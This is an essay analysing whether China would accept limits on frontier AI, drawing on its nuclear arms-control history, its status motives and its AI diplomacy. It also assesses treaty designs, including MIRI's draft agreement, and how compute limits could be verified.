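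Beijing may also doubt that the United States would keep to a ceiling. An American company could keep training in secret, and without verification China might not find out until the agreement had failed. Washington would have the same doubts about Chinese laboratories. Such distrust gives China little reason to avoid proposing a ceiling, even if it is a strong reason not to sign one. China regularly makes proposals at the UN that the United States rejects, and an American refusal of a ceiling would make Beijing look like the more responsible power.

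If China proposed a limit, other governments could hold it to that limit even after its models had caught up. If Chris McGuire is right that China believes it can catch up without a limit, it would gain little from one and might soon regret having asked for it. Together with the priority on growth, this explains China's silence better than the chip controls or distrust do.

### Human-level AI or wide use

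The value of a limit to China also depends on what China wants from AI. Many Americans assume China is racing to build AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Others think the Chinese government mainly wants to spread useful AI through factories, offices and public services.

The case that China puts wide use of AI ahead of reaching human-level AI first rests on the government's own plans, especially "AI Plus" and its target for the use of AI agents. China has also allowed more than a thousand models to compete on price, whereas a state that wanted to reach human-level AI first would probably concentrate its scarce chips in one or two laboratories.

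The case for a race rests more on the companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is human-level AI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. The size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggests that Moonshot also has ambitions beyond routine uses such as customer service. The government has broad ambitions too. In its 2017 AI plan, it set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Xi has told officials to keep the initiative in AI.

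These positions are compatible. The state can aim for wide use of AI while private companies pursue frontier models, and it benefits from whatever they achieve. Qian warns that Americans often mistake Chinese policy documents for achievements. Claims by company founders call for the same caution, because founders need to impress investors. The public evidence favours wide use as the government's present priority, but it doesn't rule out a secret programme, or a change of plan if one of the companies came close to human-level AI.

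A ceiling on frontier AI has limited appeal for Beijing. If it mainly wants AI to be widely used, matching the United States at the frontier isn't worth much diplomatic effort. If it wants to win a race with the United States, a ceiling would keep it from taking the lead.

### How large a lead is enough

In his September essay, Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. If they slow down more than that, he wrote, projects linked to the Communist Party "will pull ahead".

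The arithmetic supports him, provided China doesn't slow down too. However much the United States slows down, it can delay its models by no more than the length of its lead before China draws level. With a lead of seven months, it could run at half speed for 14 months, making seven months' worth of progress and so delaying its models by seven months. At three-quarters speed it could continue for 28 months, and the delay would again be seven months.

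A lead of six to eight months is well short of the year or two Amodei hoped to gain, which is why he supports chip controls and measures against distillation. If half of China's progress comes from following American companies, the present lead would allow about twice as much delay, because China would slow down along with them. If the United States cut off that half completely without slowing China's own work, American companies could work at half speed indefinitely and China would never catch up. This helps explain why the controls appeal to someone who wants to slow down, and why Beijing doubts that the proposal is only about safety.

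Qian objects that no lead ever seems large enough. During Qian's visit to Washington, several people said that the United States needed stricter controls first, so that it would feel more comfortable slowing down. When Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Amodei writes that the lead should be "as large as possible". Qian concludes that the obstacle is mainly psychological, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down.

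Qian argues that several supposed Chinese advantages that sustain the fear matter little for the frontier. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, although famous researchers have moved back to China. Chinese developers still buy the specialised training data they need most, even though China collects a great deal of data on its citizens.

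The reaction to Kimi K3 supports Qian's view. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that such advances showed the United States should not slow AI down with too much regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Within days, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at hacking.

But some of the caution in Washington is reasonable. When serious estimates differ by several months, a government that plans to slow down needs a margin for error, and UK AISI found that the lag in hacking ability was shrinking. Amodei's essay implies that the United States would need a lead of one to two years, because the delay it discusses is that long. The lead on Epoch's index was 14 months at its widest since 2023, just above the lower end of that range, and the United States did not slow down.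 This only partly supports Qian, because few people in government then thought AI was dangerous enough to need a slowdown. A fairer test would be for those who want to get ahead first to name the lead at which they would slow down, before the United States has reached it.

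## How concern for status has shaped China's response to arms control and to AI

Many scholars of Chinese foreign policy consider status an important motive, and measures of China's lag in AI and share of compute do not capture it. Status is the rank and respect that other states grant a state, as distinct from its material power. The best evidence about this motive comes from nuclear arms control, where China also had to decide whether to accept limits while it was behind.

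### What the theories predict

In a material account of treaty decisions, based only on weapons, money and security, a government signs if the treaty will leave it safer or richer, and praise matters only if it brings aid, trade or allies.

In *Status Seekers*, Larson and Shevchenko (2010) argue that China and Russia also want standing for its own sake. They draw on social identity theory, a psychological theory that people want their groups to be distinctive and well regarded. They describe three strategies for a state that is unhappy with its rank. It can copy the leading states in the hope that they will admit it, as Catherine the Great did when she tried to westernise Russia, an example from their later book, *Quest for Status*. It can try to equal or beat the leading states. Or it can seek recognition on some other scale, which the theory calls social creativity. A review from Air University,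 the US Air Force's academic centre, describes social creativity as turning a potential negative into a positive.

The choice depends partly on whether the leading group is open to newcomers and whether its lead looks secure. The Belfer Center's *Prestige Matters*, a summary by the same two scholars, applies this to the 1990s. The Clinton administration made China's entry into prestigious institutions conditional on progress towards democracy and free markets. China competed for prestige, but its missile tests in the Taiwan Strait frightened its neighbours. It then accepted that the American lead was secure and sought status in other areas, for example by sponsoring talks on North Korea's nuclear programme and taking part in regional organisations.

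Larson and Shevchenko therefore expect China to cooperate more when cooperation raises its prestige, even if China gains nothing material. They also expect it to stop cooperating or obstruct others' efforts when they exclude it. An explanation based on material interests predicts neither, unless recognition or exclusion also affects China's wealth or security.

Johnston (2007), in *Social States*, examines what happens to a state after it joins an institution. Its diplomats may copy other members, be persuaded by arguments, or respond to praise and shame without changing their minds, which Johnston calls social influence. If he is right, a government will find it harder to refuse a treaty when every comparable state has accepted it than when several others also refuse, even though the military disadvantage of accepting is the same.

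Both theories risk fitting almost any choice China makes. Joining a treaty can be read as copying the leaders, and founding its own organisation as being creative. High rank also brings bargaining power, so a government interested only in power would often seek status too. The useful cases for identifying a concern for status are those in which the audience changed while the material terms stayed the same, or in which China gave up something substantial to win approval.

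### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides its members into two classes. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons, and all others promise not to acquire any. China had tested its first bomb in 1964 and so could have joined as a nuclear-weapon state, but it refused to sign and called the treaty discriminatory, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*.

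Chinese accounts explain China's initial refusal to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as solidarity with weaker states. Zhan (2022), in *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)*, describes China as siding with the Third World against an American and Soviet nuclear monopoly. The state broadcaster CGTN, in *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*, says that in the 1970s Beijing saw the treaty as a conspiracy by the two superpowers. Beijing also complained that the treaty contained no promise not to use nuclear weapons against states without them.

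A simple version of the status theory has trouble explaining China's refusal to sign the treaty, because signing would have given it a legal place among the great powers. The theory can still explain the refusal if China's leaders cared more about their standing among poorer countries. They also had a grievance, since the government in Taiwan still held China's seat at the UN and had signed the treaty in China's name. But an explanation based on material interests requires fewer assumptions, because China could keep its weapons without joining, and signing would have stopped it from helping other countries build theirs.

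In August 1991 Premier Li Peng told Japan's visiting prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, that China had decided in principle to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*, France had announced the same intention earlier that year, and about 135 other countries had already signed. Staying out would have left China as the only acknowledged nuclear power outside the treaty. China joined in March 1992.

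A Chinese participant's account, published by the Wilson Center (2016), suggests that Beijing still objected to the treaty's terms when it joined. China issued a statement of reservations at the time, and still thought the treaty favoured the nuclear powers and should have mentioned no first use, a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. It changed its position because "the trend was very clear", as the superpowers and their blocs reached one agreement after another. *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (Gill and Medeiros, 2000) links the decision to China's efforts to repair its image after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

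China had good material reasons to join. The treaty put no limit on its arsenal and made neighbours such as Japan and South Korea less likely to build bombs. But both had been true for two decades, so they can't explain the timing. China's isolation after 1989 and France's decision explain it better. Isolation also had a material side, because China wanted foreign loans and trade to recover, and the record doesn't show how much each consideration mattered.

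In 1968, China condemned the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's distinction between nuclear-weapon states and other states. It joined in 1992 as a nuclear-weapon state, with that distinction still in place. This shows that China can accept an unequal treaty when it is in the favored group. Joining required few sacrifices, so the case provides little evidence of how much China would give up for status.

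### The test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty required more of China. By the usual counts, China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States 1,030. Test data help a country maintain its warheads and design new ones, so a ban that applied equally to both countries would leave China with permanently less data than the United States. The ban would also be monitored. Johnson (2013), in *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice*, describes a network that detects underground explosions and has detected North Korea's.

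China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, although Chinese military scientists had deep reservations. According to Gill and Medeiros, this was the first time China had agreed in a multilateral treaty to cap its own weapons capabilities under verifiable conditions.

China became the only country still testing nuclear weapons during the negotiations, which ran from January 1994 to August 1996. Russia, Britain and the United States had already stopped, and France, which resumed testing in September 1995, finished in January 1996. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near China's test site at Lop Nor, formally protested. When China announced its last test in July 1996, it said it was stopping partly in response to an appeal from "the vast number of non-nuclear-weapon states".

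Johnston uses the test ban as one of his cases, and the timing suits his theory well. Two other explanations compete with it, however.

One is financial pressure from Japan, which suspended the grant part of its aid after a Chinese nuclear test in May 1995 and in August froze government grants for the rest of that year. Some analysts thought that China called off a test that autumn to avoid further cuts. But China tested again in June and July 1996, and Japan considered withholding its much larger soft loans but took no further action. After China signed the test ban treaty, the two countries began negotiating loans worth about $5.3 billion. Japanese pressure probably helped persuade China to sign, but it had failed to stop the tests.

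The other is that China had finished the tests it most needed. On 5 October 1993, the same day it exploded a nuclear device, China promised to help conclude a treaty by 1996, which gave its scientists up to three more years to test. CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a Stanford report sympathetic to the Chinese delegation, says that China already had an effective force for self-defence by the time it signed. It also mentions China's wish for a peaceful setting in which to develop its economy.

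China reduced its risk further through the terms of the test ban treaty. It resisted inspection rules that it thought others could abuse, and insisted that every country able to test should join before the treaty took effect. India objected and proposed that ratification by any 65 countries should be enough, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The proposal failed, and the treaty has never entered into force. The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* blames China's stubbornness for this more than India's.

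India's response to the test ban treaty also shows that international disapproval does not always work. India blocked the treaty in Geneva, where every member had a veto, so other governments took it to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to three. India endured the criticism, refused to sign and tested weapons in 1998. In 1996 China already had a recognised arsenal and had finished a series of tests, while India had neither. Disapproval seems to have worked on China, which had less to give up by agreeing to the ban.

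China has still not ratified the treaty. Neither has the United States, whose Senate voted it down in 1999, so China attracts little blame for waiting. China also has a military reason to avoid being bound before its rival, and the available evidence doesn't show how much each reason explains the delay. Compliance is also in dispute. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Chinese and American officials have met quietly this year to discuss US allegations that China has resumed testing.

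Even with these caveats, the test ban is the best evidence that concern for status has influenced China. China accepted a real restriction that its weapons scientists opposed, when no other nuclear power was left to share the blame for holding out. But it agreed late, and on terms that have kept the treaty from entering into force for 30 years.

### Nuclear limits with Washington and Moscow

China has never accepted a limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal. It has rejected Donald Trump's idea of three-way negotiations since 2019, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026), and proposes instead that nuclear powers promise one another no first use. In October 2026 foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning again called the demand unfair, saying that China's arsenal was much smaller and that the United States should take the lead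 in disarming, the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az reported, citing Anadolu Agency. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2026 China had about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420, including retired ones.

China's conditions for joining nuclear arms control talks have changed. Gill and Medeiros record that in the early 1980s it said it would consider taking part once the United States and the Soviet Union had halved their arsenals. By 1988 it was asking for "drastic" or "substantial" cuts. The American stockpile has since fallen from more than 20,000 warheads to about 3,700, excluding retired ones, so the original condition was met long ago. If China had only been waiting for a fair time to join, it would have joined by now, or at least said how large the cuts must be.

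China has strong material reasons to refuse arms control. *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, a Polish analysis from Portal Obronny, points out that a freeze at present levels would preserve the American and Russian advantage. China has also promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so enough of its weapons must survive an attack for it to strike back. A small force survives partly because the enemy doesn't know where it is, and inspections would help the enemy find it. According to the analysis, no offer would remove this objection while China keeps its doctrine and a fairly small arsenal.

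Status gives China another reason to refuse, since a treaty that set a lower limit for China would make its inferior status official. But its other reasons are enough to explain the refusal. Offering China, the United States and Russia the same ceiling, with checks that did not reveal where the weapons were, would help to separate the motives. If China still refused, concern for status could hardly be the reason. Such an offer is unlikely because it would require enormous cuts by the United States and Russia, which neither is considering.

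On 19 November 2026 Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a declaration with four short points. The last point in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It contains no numbers, dates or inspections.

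The declaration's format was new, but its sentence about nuclear war dated from 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on it. China had endorsed the sentence in January 2022 in the *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (White House, 2022). According to a Responsible Statecraft analysis, summarised in Arabic by Lebanon24, the declaration's importance lies in China's willingness to discuss nuclear risks in a dedicated group of three. China had held nuclear talks with Washington alone in 2023 and suspended them in 2024 over US arms sales to Taiwan.

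The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi also left out the usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before China joins in arms control. The omission is weak evidence that Beijing may be softening its position, since it comes from one welcoming speech, a month after Mao's refusal. That morning, Trump told Fox News that the Chinese were willing to stop building but had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons. If he reported them correctly, China still held to its condition and Xi had merely not repeated it in public.

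The meeting gave China recognition and required almost nothing in return. Khaleej Times' *China says Xi-Putin-Trump meeting in Shenzhen will promote global peace, stability* (2026) reports that Xi called the three countries the "main victors of World War II" and that Mao had said in advance that the meeting would have "groundbreaking significance". *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin conceded afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the meeting's decisions. In Portal Obronny's view, the dialogue gave China status and also time to enlarge its arsenal. On that reading, either benefit alone would have been reason enough to sign.

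### Signs of status in China's AI diplomacy

Judging by the nuclear cases, a sign that status is shaping China's choices is that it gives something up for recognition, or turns down something useful because the terms are demeaning. In its AI diplomacy, China has often complained about rank but has rarely done either.

On 28 September 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the AI dialogue with Washington was part of building a relationship "based on respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Global Times. This sounds like a demand for equal standing, and *Prestige Matters* recommends formal summits and strategic dialogues because they mark states as political equals. But each word also has a practical meaning. Chinese diplomats often ask for "respect" when they want Washington to stay out of Taiwan and China's domestic politics, and trade negotiators on both sides use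 "fairness" and "reciprocity" when they argue about tariffs and market access.

To test whether status or interest better explains China's position, Washington would have to offer recognition and chips separately. If it treated China as an equal in public but kept the chip controls, and China then accepted firmer duties on AI safety, status would be the better explanation. Interest would be the better explanation if China accepted the same duties in return for chips at a quiet meeting of officials with no ceremony. The September summit came fairly close to the first offer, since China got a dialogue between equals but no relief on chips. Recognition may have helped bring about that dialogue, but it did not lead to any restraint.

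China's wish to host an organisation fits the strategy of creativity. China can't yet claim the world's best models, so it presents itself as the country that shares AI and gives poorer states a voice. It can cite WAICO, based in Shanghai, to support that claim. However, a government with no interest in prestige might also have founded WAICO to gain customers and influence over standards.

If a UN agency in Geneva offered to base its technical standards on Chinese ones in exchange for WAICO closing, China's response would help show why it values the organisation. A government interested in markets would be tempted to accept, while one interested in prestige would want to keep the building, the annual ceremony and the title of founder. If Chinese models took the lead and Beijing then lost interest in WAICO, even though its commercial benefits were unchanged, the organisation would probably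 have been a substitute for first place in AI.

China's objections to rules written without it are harder to interpret, because they may reflect either concern for status or the fact that a state excluded from negotiations can't remove clauses that hurt it. The role of status is easiest to judge when the rules place no burden on China. China signed the Bletchley declaration even though it was excluded from the leaders' session there, when a government very sensitive to rank might have refused. China also supported the UN's scientific panel on AI, although other countries led those negotiations. In both cases China had some part in the process, which may be all the recognition it required.

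The best evidence that concern for status has shaped China's AI diplomacy is slight. Matt Sheehan thinks China sent a more senior official to the Paris summit than to the Bletchley one partly because France had invited it in good time. An early invitation has almost no material value, so material interests don't easily explain why it would matter. But timing was only part of Sheehan's explanation, and there is no sign that courtesy affected what China was willing to sign.

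Better evidence about China's motives would have to come from inside the government. Historians have some for the test ban because Chinese participants later described the negotiations and outsiders learned that weapons scientists had objected. A comparable record for AI would show whether officials argued that a proposal was bad for China's companies or beneath the country's dignity. Until there is one, status is a reasonable explanation for how China conducts its AI diplomacy, though interest is usually enough to explain the positions it takes.

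### Pressure to sign and reasons to refuse

Concern for status can lead China to accept a limit or to reject one. In 1996 it favoured accepting a ban on nuclear tests, because China would otherwise have been the only nuclear power still testing.

Social pressure doesn't always produce a strong commitment. In 1995 Asian governments agreed to encourage one another to publish papers on their defence policies, and China issued its first white paper on arms control about three months later. Gill and Medeiros found that it mostly promoted positions China had already made public. Mantilla argues in *Deflective Cooperation* that weak international institutions often begin when governments under social pressure still disagree about an idea's merits and settle for something that saves face. If China's government feared being called the spoiler on AI, it could likewise sign a text that changed nothing.

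A few years later, concern for status led China to stop reporting its arms trade to a UN register. China was protesting because the United States had listed its own arms sales to Taiwan there, as though Taiwan were a country. The American entry didn't change what China would reveal by reporting, so material interests do little to explain the protest.

A country can also come to resent a lower rank fixed by treaty more over time. *The Delusion of Peak China*, a Foreign Affairs essay, argues that rising powers cooperate when the international order lets them move up and its procedures are fair. One of its examples is Japan, which accepted restraints at the Washington Naval Conference in the early 1920s. The treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. But Japan later demanded equality and in 1934 gave notice that it would leave the treaty,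 which makes the example less encouraging.

China may be more patient than Japan because it expects its status to rise. *Fears of Falling Short versus Anxieties of Decline* (2020) argues that whether a state is rising or declining affects the risks it will take for status, which helps explain why Russia has been more confrontational than China. A state that expects to rank higher in ten years has little reason to fight over its current rank or to sign an agreement that fixes it.

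For AI, much would therefore depend on the wording of a limit. A ban on systems that copy themselves without permission would apply equally to every developer and would not rank countries. A rule that allowed American companies more compute than Chinese ones would give China a lower status, like that of non-nuclear states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China joined as a nuclear power. An equal slowdown falls between these two cases. Its wording would treat both countries the same, but it would keep China behind for longer, and Chinese critics could argue that China had agreed to second place.

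China is also under very little pressure to accept any limit. The United States opposes global controls, so China would not be alone in declining them, and the developing countries whose approval it seeks mostly want more access to AI and a say in its rules. Freedman (2025), in *Can Status Competition Save the World?*, argues that what earns states prestige can change, and that green energy may become a source of it. Restraint in AI could also become one, but in 2026 countries still gain prestige by releasing stronger models. When China gave up nuclear testing, the other four recognised nuclear powers had already stopped, whereas no country with a frontier AI developer has yet accepted a limit that China could be blamed for refusing.

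## Could a treaty give China a secure voice?

China's present say over American AI depends on a dialogue that either government could let lapse. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the dialogue is not a form of arms control because it has no means of enforcement or verification. A treaty could give China a more secure say, although some of the powers it might grant would survive a hostile American president much better than others.

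### Five kinds of say

China's first chance to influence a treaty is in helping to draft it, and that influence can also last the longest. Once the treaty is in force, a new government in Washington can't rewrite it alone, and the terms remain legally binding when the balance of power shifts. But a treaty binds only the states that accept it. American diplomats spent nine years helping to write the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and the United States never joined.

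A vote has little effect unless enough other states vote the same way. A veto is more secure because it doesn't depend on other states' support or on economic weight. Russia kept the Soviet Union's veto in the Security Council after 1991, when its economy was collapsing. But a veto can only stop decisions, so China could not use one to make a new American administration pay its dues or admit inspectors.

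Posts in the secretariat, the permanent staff who prepare decisions and write technical papers, give a country influence that outsiders seldom notice. But a country can easily lose these posts, because appointments and budgets come up for renewal every few years. At the World Trade Organization, the United States blocked new appeal judges under presidents of both parties while remaining a member, and from December 2019 too few judges were left to hear appeals.

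A government keeps what it learns from inspections even after they end. If Chinese inspectors visited American data centres for three years and a new president then sent them home, China would still know where the largest centres were and roughly what they could train. That knowledge could be worth more than a vote to the country that is behind in AI.

A say over amendments protects China's other powers, since without it the other parties could vote away its veto. But Washington could use the same rule to block changes that a stronger China later wanted. China has faced this problem at the International Monetary Fund, where the United States has enough votes to block a change in voting shares. Members agreed in 2010 to raise China's share, but the change took effect only in 2016, after Congress approved it.

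None of these powers would bind the United States if it left the treaty. American presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a Senate vote, as Trump did in 2019 with the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

### A draft with two vetoes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has published a draft agreement that would give China all five. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has 15 articles, each with a commentary. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. The Council would act by consensus and appoint the head of a technical body, and each member could veto that body's decisions. The technical body would pass everything it learned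 to both governments. Amendments would take effect once the Council agreed to them, and the other parties could only recommend them.

The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations in total. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Companies could keep using existing models, but further training of those models would be limited to 10²³ calculations.

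These thresholds are far below today's frontier. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, according to Scher and colleagues, and Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 500 times the draft's limit. For China, the agreement would work roughly like a freeze, keeping it about as far behind the United States as it was on the day of signing. But no American company could train anything larger without China's consent, which would give China more power over the frontier than it has ever asked for.

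The draft's rules on chips would give China part of what it wants. Within 120 days, each party would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and move it into a monitored facility. The technical body would normally approve sales of AI chips between parties and refuse sales to non-parties. However, no article requires the United States to let American companies sell to China. Transfers of chipmaking equipment, even within a single country, would need the consent of the whole Council, so the United States and China could each keep advanced lithography machines out of the other's country.

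China might object most to the draft's limits on research. They cover work on better AI chips and ways to make them, because more efficient chips would make a data centre easier to hide. China is trying to replace American chips with its own, which are still much weaker. If the technical body prohibited this chip research, China would have its veto but depend on foreign chips for as long as the agreement lasted.

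The draft also authorizes "protective actions", which would let a party, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb data centres that it credibly believed a state was using to build superintelligence. The other parties would promise not to treat this as aggression. The Council would review each action, but since it decides by consensus, the United States could apparently veto censure of its own strikes. These provisions are hard to reconcile with China's insistence on sovereignty.

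Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept such terms. They outline a path of several stages, beginning with a joint declaration and later adding private disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. The September 2026 dialogue and incident channel resemble parts of the early stages.

### Four ways to build it

A US–China agreement that others join is one of at least four possible designs.

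| Design | China's likely say | Who would be bound | Who would object |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN convention open to all | Strong in drafting, then one vote among many | States that ratify, probably without the United States | The United States |
| US–China agreement that others join | A veto equal to America's | Both powers, then those who join | Many in Congress, US allies, and developing countries left without a vote |
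| WAICO with safety rules | The strongest, through hosting, staff and money | China and the other members | The United States, and members who expected few restrictions |
| Small group of frontier states | A veto under consensus, a minority under majority voting | The members, and outsiders through chip controls | Excluded states, and China if US allies outnumber it |

A UN convention is closest to what Beijing has asked for since 2023. It could follow the 1992 UN climate convention, which set broad aims and left binding targets to later agreements. China could count on support from many developing countries and perhaps from some American allies. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in November that the lack of global AI governance was an "enormous risk" and that it was "past time" to develop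 international frameworks. If the United States stayed out, though, the treaty would bind China's own companies and give China a secure say over everyone except the American companies that lead the field.

At the APEC summit in South Korea in November 2025, Xi said that WAICO could set governance rules, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. With WAICO's present membership, those rules could not bind American developers. The summit also showed how hard it is to write rules without American influence. Trump left before the leaders met, but their declaration, unlike the previous year's, did not mention multilateralism or the World Trade Organization, which analysts took as a sign of American influence. WAICO might be more useful for recruiting members to an agreement that China and the United States had already made.

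A small group could include the countries that build frontier models and those that make the equipment the models depend on. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an inspection agency and a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It also proposes a partnership between the United States and its allies, led by the United States, to develop frontier AI. China could then have a seat in the inspection agency while being left out of the partnership. Even without the partnership, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have strong claims to membership of the small group because of their chip industries. All three are American allies, so China would have little reason to join unless the group decided by consensus.

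China is not in the existing small group, the United States and nine partners, that signed a supply-chain declaration in November. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, the declaration is part of an American initiative called Pax Silica. It sets no limit on AI models, but if the signatories later added safety rules, China would have no part in writing them.

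Only the US–China agreement would reliably give China a say over American laboratories. It would also embarrass China in front of developing countries, though Wang Yi's October proposal for joint rules suggests that Beijing could accept this embarrassment.

### "Globalist regulation"

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told the other leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". He said the United States would not allow it, but also that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. In a meeting with Trump that day, Xi called for human control and closer coordination against AI's risks. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian report, describes the two as diverging on how to govern AI.

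Trump and Xi differed less than the contrast suggests, because Trump was rejecting global rules while Xi was asking for cooperation between two countries, without proposing a limit. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, in the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Trump himself called for cooperation on "super intelligence", though the account describes no agreed safety mechanism. The next day Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" with Xi. His position therefore rules out American membership of a UN convention with real powers. It leaves some room for a bilateral agreement, but not one he thinks would "stifle" the industry, as MIRI's draft plainly would.

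A later American government might want more restraint than China does. VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She is one of 435 representatives, and her party may not adopt her position. But if a future president did, China would benefit from already having an agreed role in writing the terms.

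### Equal standing in return for restraint

Suppose such a president offered China a bargain. China would accept a limit on training and let foreign inspectors check its compliance. In return, it would write the rules jointly with the United States, inspect American data centres on the same terms and have an equal veto. The United States would get a verified limit on Chinese development, so it could continue its own slowdown even after its lead ran out.

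Giving China equal standing would be a large concession for the United States, even if it supplied no chips. Chinese officials could delay a training run in Texas, and members of Congress who object to selling China chips would be unlikely to welcome that. The United States would also keep its advantage in computing power, so China would probably ask for chips as well.

Chips pose a problem because they keep working after a treaty fails. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could do 10²² calculations in about a week. At the same efficiency, 100,000 of them could train Grok 4 again in about two months. If China bought that many under the agreement and then expelled the inspectors, it could have a new frontier model before other governments had agreed on sanctions. American companies already have enough chips to do the same, so China would face this danger from the treaty's first day.

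The United States could reduce the danger by delivering chips in instalments, each after a period of verified compliance, or China could use chips in a third country that both sides monitored. Scher and colleagues also mention mutual kill switches, which would let each government permanently disable the other's chips, but they leave them out of their draft. Kill switches would give the two countries a kind of equal standing by making them equally vulnerable, but neither military is likely to want them in its own computers.

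### What inspectors would need to see

Inspectors would have to establish four things, which get harder in roughly this order: how many AI chips a country had, where they were, what they were computing and whether any were hidden.

Much of the technology for monitoring a known data centre already exists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a site as highly feasible, with less than two years of preparation. Most large data centres already have fences and cameras, although foreign inspectors would probably want to install their own cameras and point them at the chips.

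Inspectors would need more access to find out what the chips are doing. They could measure power use and network traffic, since training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. They could also ask the operator to declare each job, then rerun a sample to check whether the results matched. For runs between its two thresholds, MIRI's draft would let inspectors see all the training code and data under supervision, but not remove any. Chinese and American companies would each be showing their most valuable secrets to the other country's officials.

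Security features built into chips could replace some of these visits. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what, considering only methods that could be working in about a year. They designed these methods to enforce American export controls but think the methods could also help monitor an international agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that current export controls assume someone can check how buyers use chips after a sale and detect resale through third countries, but provide no way to do either. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors on site because, by an estimate they use, chip features that could withstand a government's attempts to defeat them may take two to five years to develop.

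Hidden data centres are the weak point in enforcing a treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that they focus mostly on facilities inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could police those facilities, because inspectors could cut the power as a last resort, and could track new chips, because so few companies make the essential parts. But satellites reliably detect only data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough to run some 10,000 H100s. Epoch AI has located the buildings that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million chips to particular companies and attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners.

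A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could break MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ calculations in a little over a day, but it would need about 19 months to repeat the training of Grok 4. A limit near today's frontier would be much easier to verify than MIRI's, because breaking it secretly would take either a very large site or a very long time. That advantage would shrink, since better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given ability by about two thirds a year. After three years at that rate, 370 chips could do what 10,000 do now. MIRI's draft restricts research as well for this reason.

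Limits on research are even harder to check, because a few people working on an idea don't use enough power or produce enough heat to be detected. Scher and colleagues propose that American and Chinese officials interview researchers in each other's countries and offer asylum to whistleblowers. They argue that the number of people to monitor is manageable, since the leading companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that studies of this kind could also help people evade the restrictions.

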